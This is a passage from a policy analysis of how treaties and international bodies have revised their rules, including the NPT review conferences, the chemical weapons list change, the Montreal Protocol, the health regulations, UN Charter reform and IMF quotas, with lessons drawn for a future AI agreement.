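Suppose there are 200 agreements, half on stable subjects and half on unstable ones. Without a review clause, 10% of the stable agreements and 50% of the unstable ones fail. A review clause halves both rates. States put one in 20 of the stable agreements and 80 of the unstable ones, with these results:

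| Subject | Failures with a review clause | Failures without one |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | 1 of 20 | 8 of 80 |
| Unstable | 20 of 80 | 10 of 20 |
| All agreements | 21 of 100 | 18 of 100 |

The clause halves the risk of failure for every agreement, yet agreements with it fail slightly more often overall. A researcher who knew which subjects were stable could see the benefit by comparing agreements within each row. In practice, nobody can fully measure how unstable a subject looked to the negotiators.

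The opposite error is also possible, making review clauses look more useful than they are. States that care most about a problem may be the most likely to negotiate a review clause, and their agreements might last because of that commitment.

Researchers could avoid this problem if states had included the clauses for reasons unrelated to a treaty's subject, such as habit. Debre and Dijkstra note that many founding treaties follow the same template. But copied clauses are nearly identical, which leaves little to compare. Koremenos argues that states tailor clauses to the problem a treaty addresses, in which case the clauses vary but selection distorts the comparison. Both may be right about the texts they studied, since Koremenos studied treaties in general, while Debre and Dijkstra studied the founding treaties of organizations.

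Even a study that solved the selection problem would need a better measure of success than survival. That measure would favor a "zombie" organization, which still operates but achieves little, over the European Coal and Steel Community, which ended on schedule in 2002 after fifty years. Debre and Dijkstra's method counts it as a "failure" that the WTO replaced the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, although the WTO had a wider mandate. To judge a review clause, researchers would have to record how often members changed the rules after a review and whether the new rules worked better.

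## Case histories of revising rules: weapons, ozone and health

Five long-running agreements have detailed records of what their members did after a review. They cover nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, the ozone layer and the international spread of disease. Parties to the three weapons treaties hold review conferences, which customarily decide by consensus. The ozone treaty, the health regulations and one part of the chemical weapons treaty have easier procedures that let most members change a rule even if a few disagree.

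Five cases are too few for statistical analysis, and treaties on weapons and refrigerants differ in more than their procedures. The most informative comparisons are therefore between two procedures within the same treaty, where the members and the subject are nearly the same.

### Eleven reviews of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, five nuclear-weapon states (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) promise to pursue disarmament, and all other parties promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. About every five years, the parties try to agree on a final document that assesses how the treaty is working and recommends further steps. The document does not change the treaty, so it should be easier to agree on than an amendment. The United Nations' *2015 Review Conference of the Parties to the Treaty* gives the results of these attempts up to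 2015, and the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) gives the later ones.

| Year | Agreed final document? | What decided the result |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | Yes | Parties criticized the arms race but agreed that the treaty was limiting the spread of weapons |
| 1980 | No | Dispute over disarmament by the nuclear-weapon states |
| 1985 | Yes | Parties recorded their remaining disputes outside the agreed declaration |
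| 1990 | No | Dispute over a ban on all nuclear tests |
| 1995 | No | Parties could not agree on a review, but extended the treaty indefinitely |
| 2000 | Yes | Parties agreed on practical steps toward disarmament |
| 2005 | No | Disputes over priorities and the status of earlier promises |
| 2010 | In part | Parties agreed on an action plan, but only "took note" of the president's review |
| 2015 | No | Dispute over a zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East |
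| 2022 | No | Dispute over Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear plant |
| 2026 | No | Dispute over wording on Iran |

Counting 2010, the parties agreed on a document at four of the eleven conferences, and at none of the last three. Reaching Critical Will's *History of the NPT 1975-1995* also lists 1995 as a success, but according to the UN account, the parties failed to agree on a review that year.

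In 1985, the parties reached consensus on a declaration by leaving their worst disputes out of it. The non-aligned states had drafted two resolutions, one for a halt to nuclear tests and one for a freeze on nuclear arms. They did not ask for a vote because everyone realized that voting would destroy the consensus on the rest. Instead, they accepted having the drafts printed alongside the declaration, together with statements by Iran and Iraq about attacks on nuclear plants.

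At each of the last three NPT review conferences, a dispute about one region prevented agreement on the whole document. Goodman (2026) concludes in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that the conferences should not focus on regional issues, even though they cannot ignore them. The 1985 compromise shows how this might work, but this approach depends on governments wanting the rest of the document more than they want to win the regional dispute.

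### How a majority made the treaty permanent

The 1995 conference also had to decide how long the treaty should last, which required only a majority of its 178 parties. According to the United Nations' *Verbatim Record of the 17th Meeting* (1995), a Canadian proposal for indefinite extension had 111 sponsors, well above the 90 votes required. Indonesia and 13 other states sponsored a rival proposal for renewable 25-year terms.

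*The NPT in 1995* (Kimball and Rydell, 2020) explains that supporters of indefinite extension could have won a vote, but the parties wanted to settle such an important question by consensus if they could. They put together a package that included more thorough future reviews and a list of goals, one of which was to finish a treaty against nuclear tests by September 1996. A separate resolution endorsed a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

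The conference president, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, then said that a majority clearly supported indefinite extension and asked whether anyone objected to adopting the decisions without a vote. Nobody objected, but minutes later Malaysia's delegate said that the extension did not have Malaysia's agreement and that a secret ballot would have produced a different result. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, calls the arrangement a clever solution that saved face for governments that could not openly endorse permanence.

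The possibility of a vote shaped the result, although nobody voted. A state that opposed permanence could not stop it, so its best option was to bargain for something in return. At an ordinary review, the same state could have blocked the document.

Opponents of permanence had trouble getting what they had bargained for. Negotiators finished the test ban in 1996, but it has still not entered into force. According to Johnson (2005), in *Politics and Protection*, talks on ending the production of nuclear explosive material had not begun ten years after the bargain. Malaysia had argued that 25-year terms would give the parties a continuing legal basis for judging the nuclear-weapon states, and later events made this argument look stronger.

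### Four failed reviews since 2005

In 2005, Egypt blocked the president's draft agenda because it did not mention the commitments made in 2000. The conference ended with a document that listed its participants, officials and papers. Johnson notes that some governments counted this as a success because no new text had replaced the commitments of 1995 and 2000. Under a consensus rule, a government can keep earlier commitments in place by blocking a new agreement.

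By 2015, the resolution on the Middle East that had helped win the extension was twenty years old and still unfulfilled. The parties could not agree on a proposal for a conference about the zone. The Arms Control Association says the United States blocked consensus, while Batsanov, Chernavskikh and Khlopkov (2022), in *10th NPT Review Conference*, add Canada and the United Kingdom.

Russia blocked the next document on 26 August 2022 because of passages about the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in Ukraine, which its forces had occupied (Rosa Hernández and Kimball, 2022, *Russia Blocks NPT Conference Consensus Over Ukraine*). Batsanov and colleagues, who lean toward Russia's side, suspect that some Western governments insisted on the wording to push Russia into blocking the document. This is hard to verify, but a consensus rule does allow one state to veto a text and the others to word it so that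 the state will have to. Delegates had already found compromise wording on Australia's planned nuclear submarines and on North Korea, which was lost with the rest of the draft.

Austria's delegation remarked in 2022 that the parties could agree only when no state wanted the blame for breaking consensus. On 22 May 2026, the conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, judged that consensus was out of reach and never put the eight-page draft forward, so no state had to take that blame. A major obstacle was a clause stating that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Diplomats told the Arms Control Association that the United States insisted on criticism of Iran. Iran rejected the criticism and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities.

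Viet described a third failure as "disastrous for this regime". RIA Novosti (2026) reported that the Russian foreign ministry did not consider the lack of an agreed document a tragedy. By October, the Arms Control Association's *Out of the Ashes* (2026) was describing the review process as "becoming irrelevant". The treaty's obligations continue whether or not a review succeeds, but the parties have now gone sixteen years without agreeing on new commitments.

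### Biological weapons since 2001

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a whole class of weapons but provides for no inspections. In the 1990s, its parties began negotiating a protocol, an additional treaty, under which states would have declared their most relevant laboratories and factories and accepted visits to them. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch violators and could expose biodefense work and trade secrets, and the negotiations stopped. When the United States proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate that December, the parties suspended their review conference for a year.

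The next serious attempt began 21 years later, when the 2022 review conference set up a working group on strengthening the convention. The group works by consensus and covers seven topics, including verification. It is also meant to recommend two new mechanisms, one for reviewing science and technology and one for international cooperation. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), by the independent observer Richard Guthrie, describes the group's progress. In December 2025, the group ran out of time with a third of its draft report still to go through and had to schedule an extra session, according to CBW Events (2025).

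CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) records that delegates had agreed formally or informally on 93.5% of the text by late August 2026. This figure probably makes agreement look closer than it is, because a state may still go back on any paragraph until the group adopts the whole report. At the start of the August session, several delegations declined to confirm in the formal meeting what they had accepted in informal talks.

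The remaining text also includes some of the hardest questions. The chair set aside a dispute over how far the new bodies should work by consensus. Delegations disagreed about whether the science mechanism should report every year or only to the five-yearly review conferences. Because the convention covers a fast-changing science, the reporting schedule may matter more than most of the settled text. The chair mentioned recent reports of researchers using AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature.

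Iran and Russia have objected at recent sessions. In August, the United States resisted a provision that would let donors outside the convention, such as the European Union, pay into a cooperation fund.

The group's final session opens on 7 December 2026 and lasts five days. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". If the group succeeds, the 2027 review conference could start using the new mechanisms immediately. Otherwise, states might have to wait until the next conference, in 2032. Some delegates have privately begun to wonder whether a different forum might work better. Guthrie considers the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons, an obvious choice. Moving there would be another case of states switching forums because they cannot revise the existing rules.

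### Two procedures in the chemical weapons treaty

The Chemical Weapons Convention allows a closer comparison because the same states used two procedures within a few years. They failed to agree on a final document at their review conferences in 2018 and 2023, but in 2019 they changed the convention's list of controlled chemicals.

*CWC Review Conference Fails to Achieve Consensus* (Rozei, 2023) reports that Russia and Syria blocked the 2023 document because they objected to any mention of Syria's use of chemical weapons. The conference lasted only five days, and some observers thought a longer one might have succeeded. The Peace Research Institute Frankfurt (PRIF, 2023) argues that the parties would have failed however long they had talked.

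The change to the list followed an attack in Salisbury, England, in March 2018. The attackers poisoned a former Russian double agent with a Novichok, a type of nerve agent that the list did not include. CBW Events and the official decisions give the sequence:

1. On 16 October 2018, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of chemicals, according to OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019). Russia made a proposal of its own, with five families. Both covered the Salisbury agent.
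2. The Executive Council adopted the three countries' proposal on 14 January 2019. On 25 February it voted on Russia's and did not adopt it, because many members doubted that the fifth family met the criteria.
3. On 9 April, Russia objected to the first decision and Burundi to the second, which sent both proposals to the conference of all parties.
4. On 27 November 2019, the conference adopted both proposals by consensus, as OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General in Response to the Adoption of Two Decisions* (2019) confirms. Russia had by then dropped the disputed fifth family.

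The changes took effect in June 2020, less than twenty months after the first proposal. Russia's objection delayed the decision by several months, but the conference could have overruled it by a two-thirds vote. TribLive reported that Russia relented after making its own proposal. As in the 1995 extension of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a state that could not block the result bargained over it, and the conference did not need to vote.

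However, the change was easier to accept than the review document. The convention already banned the use of any chemical as a weapon, listed or not, so listing mainly let inspectors monitor stocks and ingredients, as Chemistry World explains. The list also named chemicals without naming anyone who had used them, whereas in 2023 the parties had to decide whether to mention Syria.

The parties could probably have outvoted Russia and Syria in 2023. According to CBW Events (2023), they have voted on substantive matters at their annual conferences, and some wanted to do so at the review. Others feared the political consequences, so the parties followed custom and did not vote. Majority rule therefore helps only if members are willing to use it, or if a potential blocker believes they are. The procedure for changing the list was available from 1997, but the parties did not use it successfully until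 22 years later, after an attack gave them a reason to.

### Successive cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals

The governments that signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987 agreed to halve their use of five chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by the end of the 1990s and to freeze their use of three halons. Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, and halons in fire extinguishers. By the first expert assessment, in 1989, the cuts looked far too small. The scientific panel found that chlorine in the upper atmosphere would have to fall below about 2 parts per billion for the Antarctic ozone hole to close. The level was about 3 parts per billion and rising.

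The panels divide the work in a way that makes their reports easy to act on. Scientists calculate how the ozone layer would respond to different schedules of cuts. A separate panel on technology and economics, with many members from industry, examines which uses of a chemical have a workable replacement and how soon companies could switch. The parties therefore receive an estimate of what is needed together with an estimate of what is feasible. They have adjusted the limits seven times:

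| Meeting | Latest full assessment | Main adjustment | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| London, 1990 | 1989 | End CFCs and most halons by 2000 | 1991 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 1991 | End CFCs by 1996 and halons by 1994 | 1993 |
| Vienna, 1995 | 1994 | End methyl bromide, a pesticide, by 2010 | 1996 |
| Montreal, 1997 | 1994 | End methyl bromide by 2005 | 1998 |
| Beijing, 1999 | 1998 | Lower the extra production allowed for developing countries' needs | 2000 |
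| Montreal, 2007 | 2006 | End nearly all use of HCFCs, an early substitute for CFCs, ten years sooner in developing countries | 2008 |
| Quito, 2018 | 2014 | Permit small remaining uses of HCFCs, such as servicing fire-protection equipment | 2019 |

Except in 2007, the phase-out dates are for developed countries, and developing countries had longer. New chemicals entered the protocol through amendments, often with mild limits that later adjustments tightened. The Copenhagen Amendment of 1992, for example, only froze methyl bromide at its 1991 level, but within five years the parties had agreed to end most uses. At the Quito meeting, the parties instead used an adjustment to loosen a rule that had proved impractical.

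Countries have since ended about 99% of their production and use of the controlled ozone-depleting chemicals. The scientific panel projected in 2022 that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. The parties can decide adjustments by vote but have never had to.

### The Kigali Amendment

Many companies replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not harm the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. Because HFCs were not on the protocol's lists, the parties could limit them only by amendment. Small island states and North American governments proposed an amendment in 2009. The parties adopted one in Kigali, Rwanda, in October 2016, and it commits most countries to cutting HFCs by 80% to 85% over about three decades.

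The drafters avoided a likely delay by requiring only 20 ratifications for the amendment to enter into force. The default rule would have required two-thirds of the parties, or about 130. The amendment took effect on 1 January 2019, but it binds only the states that ratify it, and some of the largest took much longer. China and India joined in 2021 and the United States in 2022, six years after its adoption in Kigali. About 160 of the protocol's 198 parties had ratified by the end of 2024.

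A low ratification threshold brings an amendment into force quickly, but it does not make the states whose participation matters most ratify any sooner. An AI treaty that took effect with 20 ratifications, but without the United States or China, would cover very little of the world's computing power.

### The health regulations after the pandemic

The International Health Regulations let the World Health Organization (WHO) declare an international emergency, which it did for COVID-19 on 30 January 2020. In May 2021, two expert groups reported on the response. An independent panel found that WHO could have declared the emergency eight days earlier, and that most countries wasted the month after the declaration. A committee reviewing the regulations concluded that many of the failures came from countries not applying the existing rules.

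Governments had proposed more than 300 amendments to the International Health Regulations by late 2022, and adopted a much smaller package by consensus on 1 June 2024. The package created a higher alert level, the "pandemic emergency", required each country to name an authority responsible for the regulations, and set up a committee to help countries carry them out. Under the opt-out procedure, the amendments entered into force on 19 September 2025 for the great majority of countries.

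The United States, which was already leaving WHO, rejected the amendments in July 2025, saying they threatened its sovereignty. Italy and Israel rejected them too. Austria also objected, but as a formality, because its parliament had not finished approving them before the deadline. An opt-out procedure gives governments a reason to reject a change they support if their legislatures work slowly.

Earlier opt-outs had also complicated the timetable. Iran, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovakia had rejected the 2022 amendment that shortened the deadlines, so the longer ones still applied to them. One set of amendments therefore had two deadlines and two dates of entry into force. Each further round of opt-outs could divide the members again.

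The new rules entered into force more than five and a half years after the COVID-19 emergency was declared. The opt-out procedure accounted for only the last fifteen months or so. Reviews and negotiations took up the rest, and no rule on acceptance can shorten those. The separate Pandemic Agreement is moving even more slowly. Governments have not finished its annex on sharing pathogens and now aim to complete it by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

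### How long each change took

The table compares five attempts to change rules. They differed mostly in the period before adoption, when states were still deciding whether they wanted the change.

| Attempted change | Procedure | From proposals to adoption | From adoption to entry into force | States bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCFC limits, 2007 | Adjustment | 6 months | 8 months | All parties |
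| Nerve agents, 2019 | Special procedure for the list | 13 months | 6 months | All parties |
| Health regulations, 2024 | Opt-out | About 20 months | 15 months | All that did not reject |
| HFC limits, 2016 | Ratified amendment | 7 years | 26 months | Those that ratified |
| Biological weapons protocol | New treaty, negotiated by consensus | Never adopted | None | None |

The comparison makes the slower procedures look somewhat worse than they are, because states use them for new obligations and keep the quick ones for narrow questions, such as a date or a list. A protocol on laboratory visits would have taken longer than a change to a phase-out date under any rules.

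### Why has the ozone treaty done better?

Procedure explains at least part of the ozone treaty's better record. The HCFC limits of 2007 and the HFC limits of 2016 affected the same industries and came from the same parties with the same expert panels. The HCFC limits, made by adjustment, bound every party within about fourteen months of the first proposals, while the HFC limits, made by amendment, took almost ten years to bind anyone. Procedure was not the only difference, because several governments questioned whether an ozone treaty should deal with a climate problem at all, and some worried about the cost of replacing HFCs in very hot countries. An adjustment clause might have shortened the HFC process by two or three years.

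Drafters of an AI agreement could copy this procedure, and they would have more control over it than over the other conditions that helped the ozone treaty.

Cheap substitutes also mattered. Makers of spray cans could switch to other propellants, sometimes at a saving, and electronics companies found ways to clean circuit boards without CFCs. The pesticide methyl bromide is a useful comparison because the parties, panels and procedure were the same but the substitutes were worse. American strawberry and tomato growers had no equally good replacement for many of their fields. In 2005, when developed countries were supposed to have phased it out, the parties still allowed the United States more than a third of its 1991 consumption, and exemptions continued for about another decade. This is good evidence that an easy procedure helps parties set a deadline, but how far countries meet it depends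 on the available substitutes.

AI developers mostly lack such substitutes. Other gases could cool a refrigerator without the chlorine in CFCs. But a model's ability to find flaws in software helps both defenders and attackers, and a company that gives up the model has nothing equivalent to sell. Some AI rules are closer to the limits on CFCs, because developers can test a model before release or keep better records of its training without making it less useful. Revisions to these rules should meet less resistance than a lower limit on capability.

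The small number of producers made the ozone talks simpler. The American company DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. In March 1988, it announced that it would stop, and it was already developing substitutes. Producers with new chemicals to sell could gain from a worldwide ban on the old ones. Advanced AI also has few producers, mostly in the United States and China, and several leading companies support slower development. The parallel also supports Karpf's worry about leading companies writing the rules, since limits that suit those companies are easier to pass.

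Concentration alone is not enough. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes only five nuclear-weapon states, and its reviews have often failed because the other parties thought those five were not disarming. AI may also become less concentrated as more developers approach the frontier.

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before researchers had firmly established that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone hole. Proof came within months and helped turn a 50% cut into a complete phase-out. At the start, the treaty needed a procedure for responding to scientific consensus more than it needed the consensus itself. This is encouraging for AI, because the UN Panel's "evidence dilemma" need not prevent governments from starting with modest rules that they can tighten later.

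Scientists studying ozone could measure the controlled chemicals in the open air without anyone's permission. In 2018, they reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions then fell sharply. No comparable instrument can detect an undeclared training run from another country, and the best evidence about AI progress often belongs to AI companies. An AI panel might therefore have to negotiate with them for data.

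Agreed science doesn't explain the contrast with nuclear weapons either, since nobody disputes what they do. Rivalry explains it better. Nuclear weapons may give a country power over its neighbors, which continued use of CFCs did not. The three weapons treaties have the worst record of agreed reviews, but they also deal with the subjects on which states least want to be outvoted. The quick change to the list of chemical weapons shows that rivals can still agree on narrow, technical revisions. AI rules will probably include technical questions of this kind, such as how to revise a test method, as well as questions that affect the balance of power, such as whether to limit the most capable models.

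Negotiators of the ozone treaty also gave reluctant states a reason to stay in it. Parties could not trade the controlled chemicals with countries outside the treaty, and from 1990 richer countries paid into a fund that covered poorer countries' costs of switching to substitutes. Governments could attach similar terms to an AI agreement, for instance by reserving advanced chips for its members or sharing useful models with them. Stafford and Trager's pacts, in which a leader shares its discoveries with a laggard in return for restraint, also depend on rewarding cooperation. Without such incentives, a majority could still tighten the limits by adjustment, but the outvoted states would have little reason to obey them.

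## Case histories of reforming mandates, votes and procedures

When governments added nerve agents to a list of controlled chemicals or brought forward the phase-out of CFCs, the treaty bodies kept the same members, votes and tasks. Reforming a body itself can take power from some of its members, giving them a reason to resist. At the UN and the International Monetary Fund (IMF), most disputes over reform have been about votes. The Internet Governance Forum's mandate would expire unless the UN General Assembly renewed it, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had to respond to an outside audit.

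These cases can test two expectations about AI bodies. One is that a deadline makes governments decide whether to continue a body more reliably than it makes them redesign it. The other is that states resist losing votes they already have.

### The Charter conference foreseen for 1955

In 1945, many governments disliked the veto that the UN Charter gave the five permanent members of the Security Council. Heba Aly, who directs a coalition campaigning for a review of the Charter, says in CIVICUS's *A new world order is going to emerge* (2026) that the Charter's review clause was a concession to those governments. The clause required the General Assembly to consider in 1955 whether to call a review conference, which it could do by an easier vote than in other years.

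The Assembly began preparing in 1953, commissioning a legal study of how UN bodies had applied each article of the Charter. According to the United Nations, the study was mainly meant to help with the 1955 decision on whether to hold a review conference. The US State Department's *Position Paper Prepared in the Bureau of International Organization Affairs*, written for the American delegation in 1955, reported that only the Soviet bloc opposed a conference outright, but that no substantial group of states strongly wanted one. Many governments blamed the UN's failures on its members' policies rather than on the Charter, and expected the Soviet Union to refuse to ratify any limit on the veto. But few wanted to oppose a review in public, so the Americans proposed deciding in principle to hold a conference and leaving the date open.

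In November 1955, the UN General Assembly decided that a conference to review the UN Charter "shall be held at an appropriate time", and the Security Council agreed a month later despite a Soviet vote against (Ryan, 2026, *Reviewing the UN Charter*). No such conference has ever met, although the Assembly set up a committee to arrange it and passed seven resolutions on it between 1955 and 1965. By the time of the General Assembly's *Report of the Committee on Arrangements for a Conference* (1967), the committee had little to do. Its members met for two days, heard the Soviet delegate argue that nothing justified a review, and recommended keeping the committee going.

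The deadline produced a decision on time, but it applied only to whether to hold a conference, so the Assembly could meet it without choosing a date for one. Founders of an AI body could avoid this by writing the date of the first review meeting into the founding text.

### Larger councils with the same vetoes

Members have amended the UN Charter in three rounds, the last of which took effect in 1973. The United Nations' *Amendments to Articles 23, 27, 61, 109* lists all three.

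| Adopted | Change | In force after |
|---|---|---|
| December 1963 | Security Council grows from 11 to 15 members, Economic and Social Council from 18 to 27 | 20 months |
| December 1965 | Calling a review conference takes nine Security Council votes instead of seven | 30 months |
| December 1971 | Economic and Social Council grows from 27 to 54 members | 21 months |

Latin American states and Spain had proposed larger councils in 1956, so the first round took about nine years. During that time, many newly independent countries in Africa and Asia joined the UN, and the old councils had too few seats for them. When the Assembly voted in 1963, France and the Soviet Union opposed the enlargement, while Britain and the United States abstained. All five permanent members later ratified it. Ryan suggests that the weight of the new membership changed their minds.

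The ratification dates in the United Nations' *Amendments to Articles 23, 27 and 61 of the Charter* show how much the timing of the amendments depended on the Security Council's five permanent members. About two-thirds of all UN members had ratified by early June 1965. France ratified on 24 August and the United States on 31 August, the day the amendments took effect.

The permanent members gave up their combined power to block procedural decisions. In the old Security Council, these decisions needed seven votes and there were only six elected members, so at least one permanent member had to agree. In the new one, the ten elected members can supply the required nine votes on their own. Since 1968, the same has been true of the Council's vote to call a review conference. Each permanent member kept its veto on all other matters.

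### Calls for a review conference in 2026

Interest in a conference has revived. Ryan reports that the leaders of Brazil, India and South Africa called for one in November 2024, and that Japan's prime minister told the Assembly in September 2026 that members should review the Charter. *Momentum, Finally, to Change the UN Charter* (2026) adds Kazakhstan, The Gambia and Romania. Calling a conference takes 129 votes in the Assembly, and far fewer governments are known to want one so far.

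The main objection is that any permanent member could take part for years and then refuse to ratify the result. Ryan accepts this but argues that a conference could still adopt declarations and agree on how to interpret the existing text, neither of which needs ratification. For instance, members could reaffirm a rarely applied rule that a Security Council member must abstain from certain votes on disputes to which it is a party.

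Other critics fear that a conference would weaken commitments on human rights. Aly replies, in the interview with CIVICUS, that attempts to do so in the Assembly have fallen short of the two-thirds majority needed to change the Charter. This reply is more convincing for amendments than for declarations. If a conference is useful mainly because it can adopt texts without ratification, it can also adopt texts that weaken human rights commitments without ratification.

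### UN80

UN Secretary-General António Guterres has pursued reforms that leave the Charter unchanged. His UN80 Initiative, launched in March 2025, covers the efficiency of the UN's staff, its mandates and its structure. A shortage of money is a large part of the reason. According to the United Nations, the regular budget for 2026 is $3.45 billion, about 7% less than the year before, and the UN abolished 2,900 posts. Arete News' *U.N. training merger to cut staffing by 26% under UN80 reforms* (2026) reports that two UN training bodies are merging and expect to cut their staff by 26%.

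The main result on mandates is the UN General Assembly's *Mandate creation, implementation and review for an efficient and effective United Nations* (2026), a resolution adopted on 31 March 2026, by 168 votes to 4 according to Hossain's *UN80* (2026). Members agree to put a review clause in every new or renewed mandate and encourage reviews every three to five years. Clauses that end a mandate are to appear only "as appropriate". A mandate without an end date stays valid until the UN has fully carried it out or members decide to change or end it, so a critical review has no effect by itself.

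Members also agreed to review existing mandates, but exempted those that create institutions unless members decide otherwise. The exemption probably covers the resolution that set up the UN Panel and the UN Dialogue. A separate clause provides for their review in 2027.

Guterres told the Assembly in September that UN80 had reached the stage of decisions and implementation, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls on states to carry forward UN80 Initiative* (2026). A working group has written model review clauses and will continue its work until April 2027. The Center on International Cooperation's *Walk the Talk* (2026) called the Assembly's autumn committee meetings the first real test of whether delegates would use the clauses. Guterres's term ends on 31 December, so his successor will have to complete the reforms.

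### How the United States can block changes at the IMF

The IMF lends to countries in financial trouble. Each member has a quota, which determines how much money it contributes and most of its votes. The fund's founding agreement requires a general review of quotas at least every five years, and any change needs 85% of the total votes. The increase agreed in the latest review also requires written consent from members with 85% of quotas, as IMF (2025) explains. The United States is the only member large enough to block either step alone:

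| Step | Required share | United States | All other members together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving new quotas | 85% of votes | About 16.5% | About 83.5% |
| Consenting to the increase | 85% of quotas | About 17.4% | About 82.6% |

The American share of votes is slightly smaller than its share of quotas because every member also gets an equal number of basic votes.

A modest change would end this veto. Suppose the United States has 16.5 of 100 votes. If the other members' votes grew by 12%, from 83.5 to about 93.5, the total would be 110 and the American share would fall to 15%. The others could then reach 85% without the United States. But under the present rules, they cannot make this change unless the United States votes for it.

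### The reform of 2010 and the review of 2023

The IMF's fourteenth quota review ended in December 2010, two years after the global financial crisis. Governors agreed to double total quotas and shift about six percentage points of quota share to emerging and developing economies. They also agreed that members would elect the whole executive board, which runs the fund from day to day. European governments promised to give up two board seats.

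The IMF hoped to finish these reforms by late 2012, but the change to the board required an amendment to its founding agreement, which three-fifths of the members, holding 85% of the votes, had to accept. The governors had made the quota increases conditional on this amendment, so both had to wait for the US Congress, which approved the package only in December 2015. According to the IMF, the amendment entered into force on 26 January 2016, more than five years after the governors had agreed on it.

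The delay left little time for the fifteenth review, which ended in February 2020, more than nine years after the fourteenth, with no increase. Requiring governments to review something every five years evidently does not ensure that they finish on time or change anything.

The IMF's sixteenth quota review ended in December 2023 with a 50% quota increase for every member. According to Central Banking's *IMF members approve 50% increase in quotas*, voting shares stay the same because all quotas are to rise in the same proportion, although many countries had demanded a shift. Kipruto (2023) reports in *IMF greenlights 50% quota boost for global financial stability* that the increase was approved with 92.9% of the votes. Members other than the United States hold only about 83.5%, so the United States must have voted in favor.

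Even so, the increase had not taken effect by May 2026, when the fund's board gave members another six months, until 15 November, to consent, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2026). The fund's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, had said in April that she was optimistic that Congress would approve it that year, according to Reuters' *IMF’s Georgieva says finalizing quota review would ensure ‘scary’ lending firepower* (2026). The Bretton Woods Committee's *Understanding IMF Quota Reform* presents the unchanged American vote share and veto as an advantage of the deal for the United States. If even a deal that keeps the veto needs years to get through Congress, one that removed it would probably stand little chance.

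### How the Internet Governance Forum became permanent

The Internet Governance Forum is an annual UN meeting where governments, companies, engineers and campaigners discuss internet policy. It can't make rules, so it is the closest precedent for the UN Dialogue. A world summit in Tunis asked for the forum in November 2005 and gave it five years, after which UN members would decide whether to continue it. The General Assembly could have decided by majority vote, but it normally seeks consensus on such resolutions, which gave critics some leverage.

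In 2009, before the Internet Governance Forum's first mandate expired, China argued that the forum did not deserve another five years unless it changed. Several developing countries complained that the meetings produced few concrete results and avoided the question of who controlled the internet's address system. In December 2010, the UN General Assembly renewed the mandate for five years and noted the need for improvements, but left the details to a working group of a UN commission.

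The working group missed its first deadline and reported in 2012, more than a year after the renewal. It asked for more tangible results, better working methods, steadier funding, wider participation and closer links with other organizations. The forum acted on some of these requests. From 2014, groups of participants worked between the annual meetings to collect good practices on subjects such as spam, and in 2015 the forum published policy options for bringing the next billion people online. Funding changed much less, and the small secretariat continued to rely on voluntary donations.

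In December 2015, the Assembly renewed the forum's mandate for a second time, for ten years, in a resolution cited by Afnic, the French internet registry. The resolution again asked for better working methods and more participation from developing countries. The 2015 review also set the date for the next one, according to the Internet Society's *WSIS+20 Reaffirms Multistakeholder Governance and a Lasting IGF*. The most visible change of the decade came in 2022, when the Secretary-General appointed a leadership panel of prominent people to raise the forum's profile.

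In December 2025, the Assembly made the forum permanent, as CADE's *UN member states adopt WSIS+20 outcome document* reports. It did so by consensus, although several delegations had serious reservations about the wider text, according to Digital Watch's *Afternoon session*. The forum began with a five-year mandate, which the Assembly renewed for another five years, then ten, and then indefinitely, each time without first settling the complaints about how the forum worked.

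### The audit of the climate panel

The IPCC, which governments founded in 1988, assesses research on climate change, much as the UN Panel does for AI. The IPCC's mandate has no end date. It came under scrutiny for mistakes in its 2007 assessment, including a claim that the Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. According to the IPCC, the UN Secretary-General and the IPCC's chair asked the InterAcademy Council, an organization of national science academies, on 10 March 2010 to examine how the panel wrote its reports, managed itself and communicated.

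The audit took less than six months. About 300 delegates began to deal with it that October at a meeting in Busan, as the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary of the 32nd session of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2010) records. Member governments make the IPCC's decisions by consensus, so any of them could have held up a change. They accepted most of the advice on scientific procedure and changed the advice on management:

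| Recommendation | What governments did |
|---|---|
| Improve the treatment of uncertainty and of sources without peer review | Made changes by November 2010 |
| Adopt a strict policy on conflicts of interest | Adopted one in 2011 and settled how to apply it in 2012 |
| Create an executive committee with some independent members | Created one in 2011, without independent members |
| Appoint an executive director with more authority than the existing secretary | Kept the secretary's role largely as it was |

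The InterAcademy Council's *2010 Annual Report of the IAC Executive Director* (2010) lists the early changes, and the IPCC describes the later ones. The UK was among the governments that wanted to change the IPCC's management. Its *UK response to the recommendations of the InterAcademy Council* (2010) supported an executive director and called for people from outside climate science on the committee.

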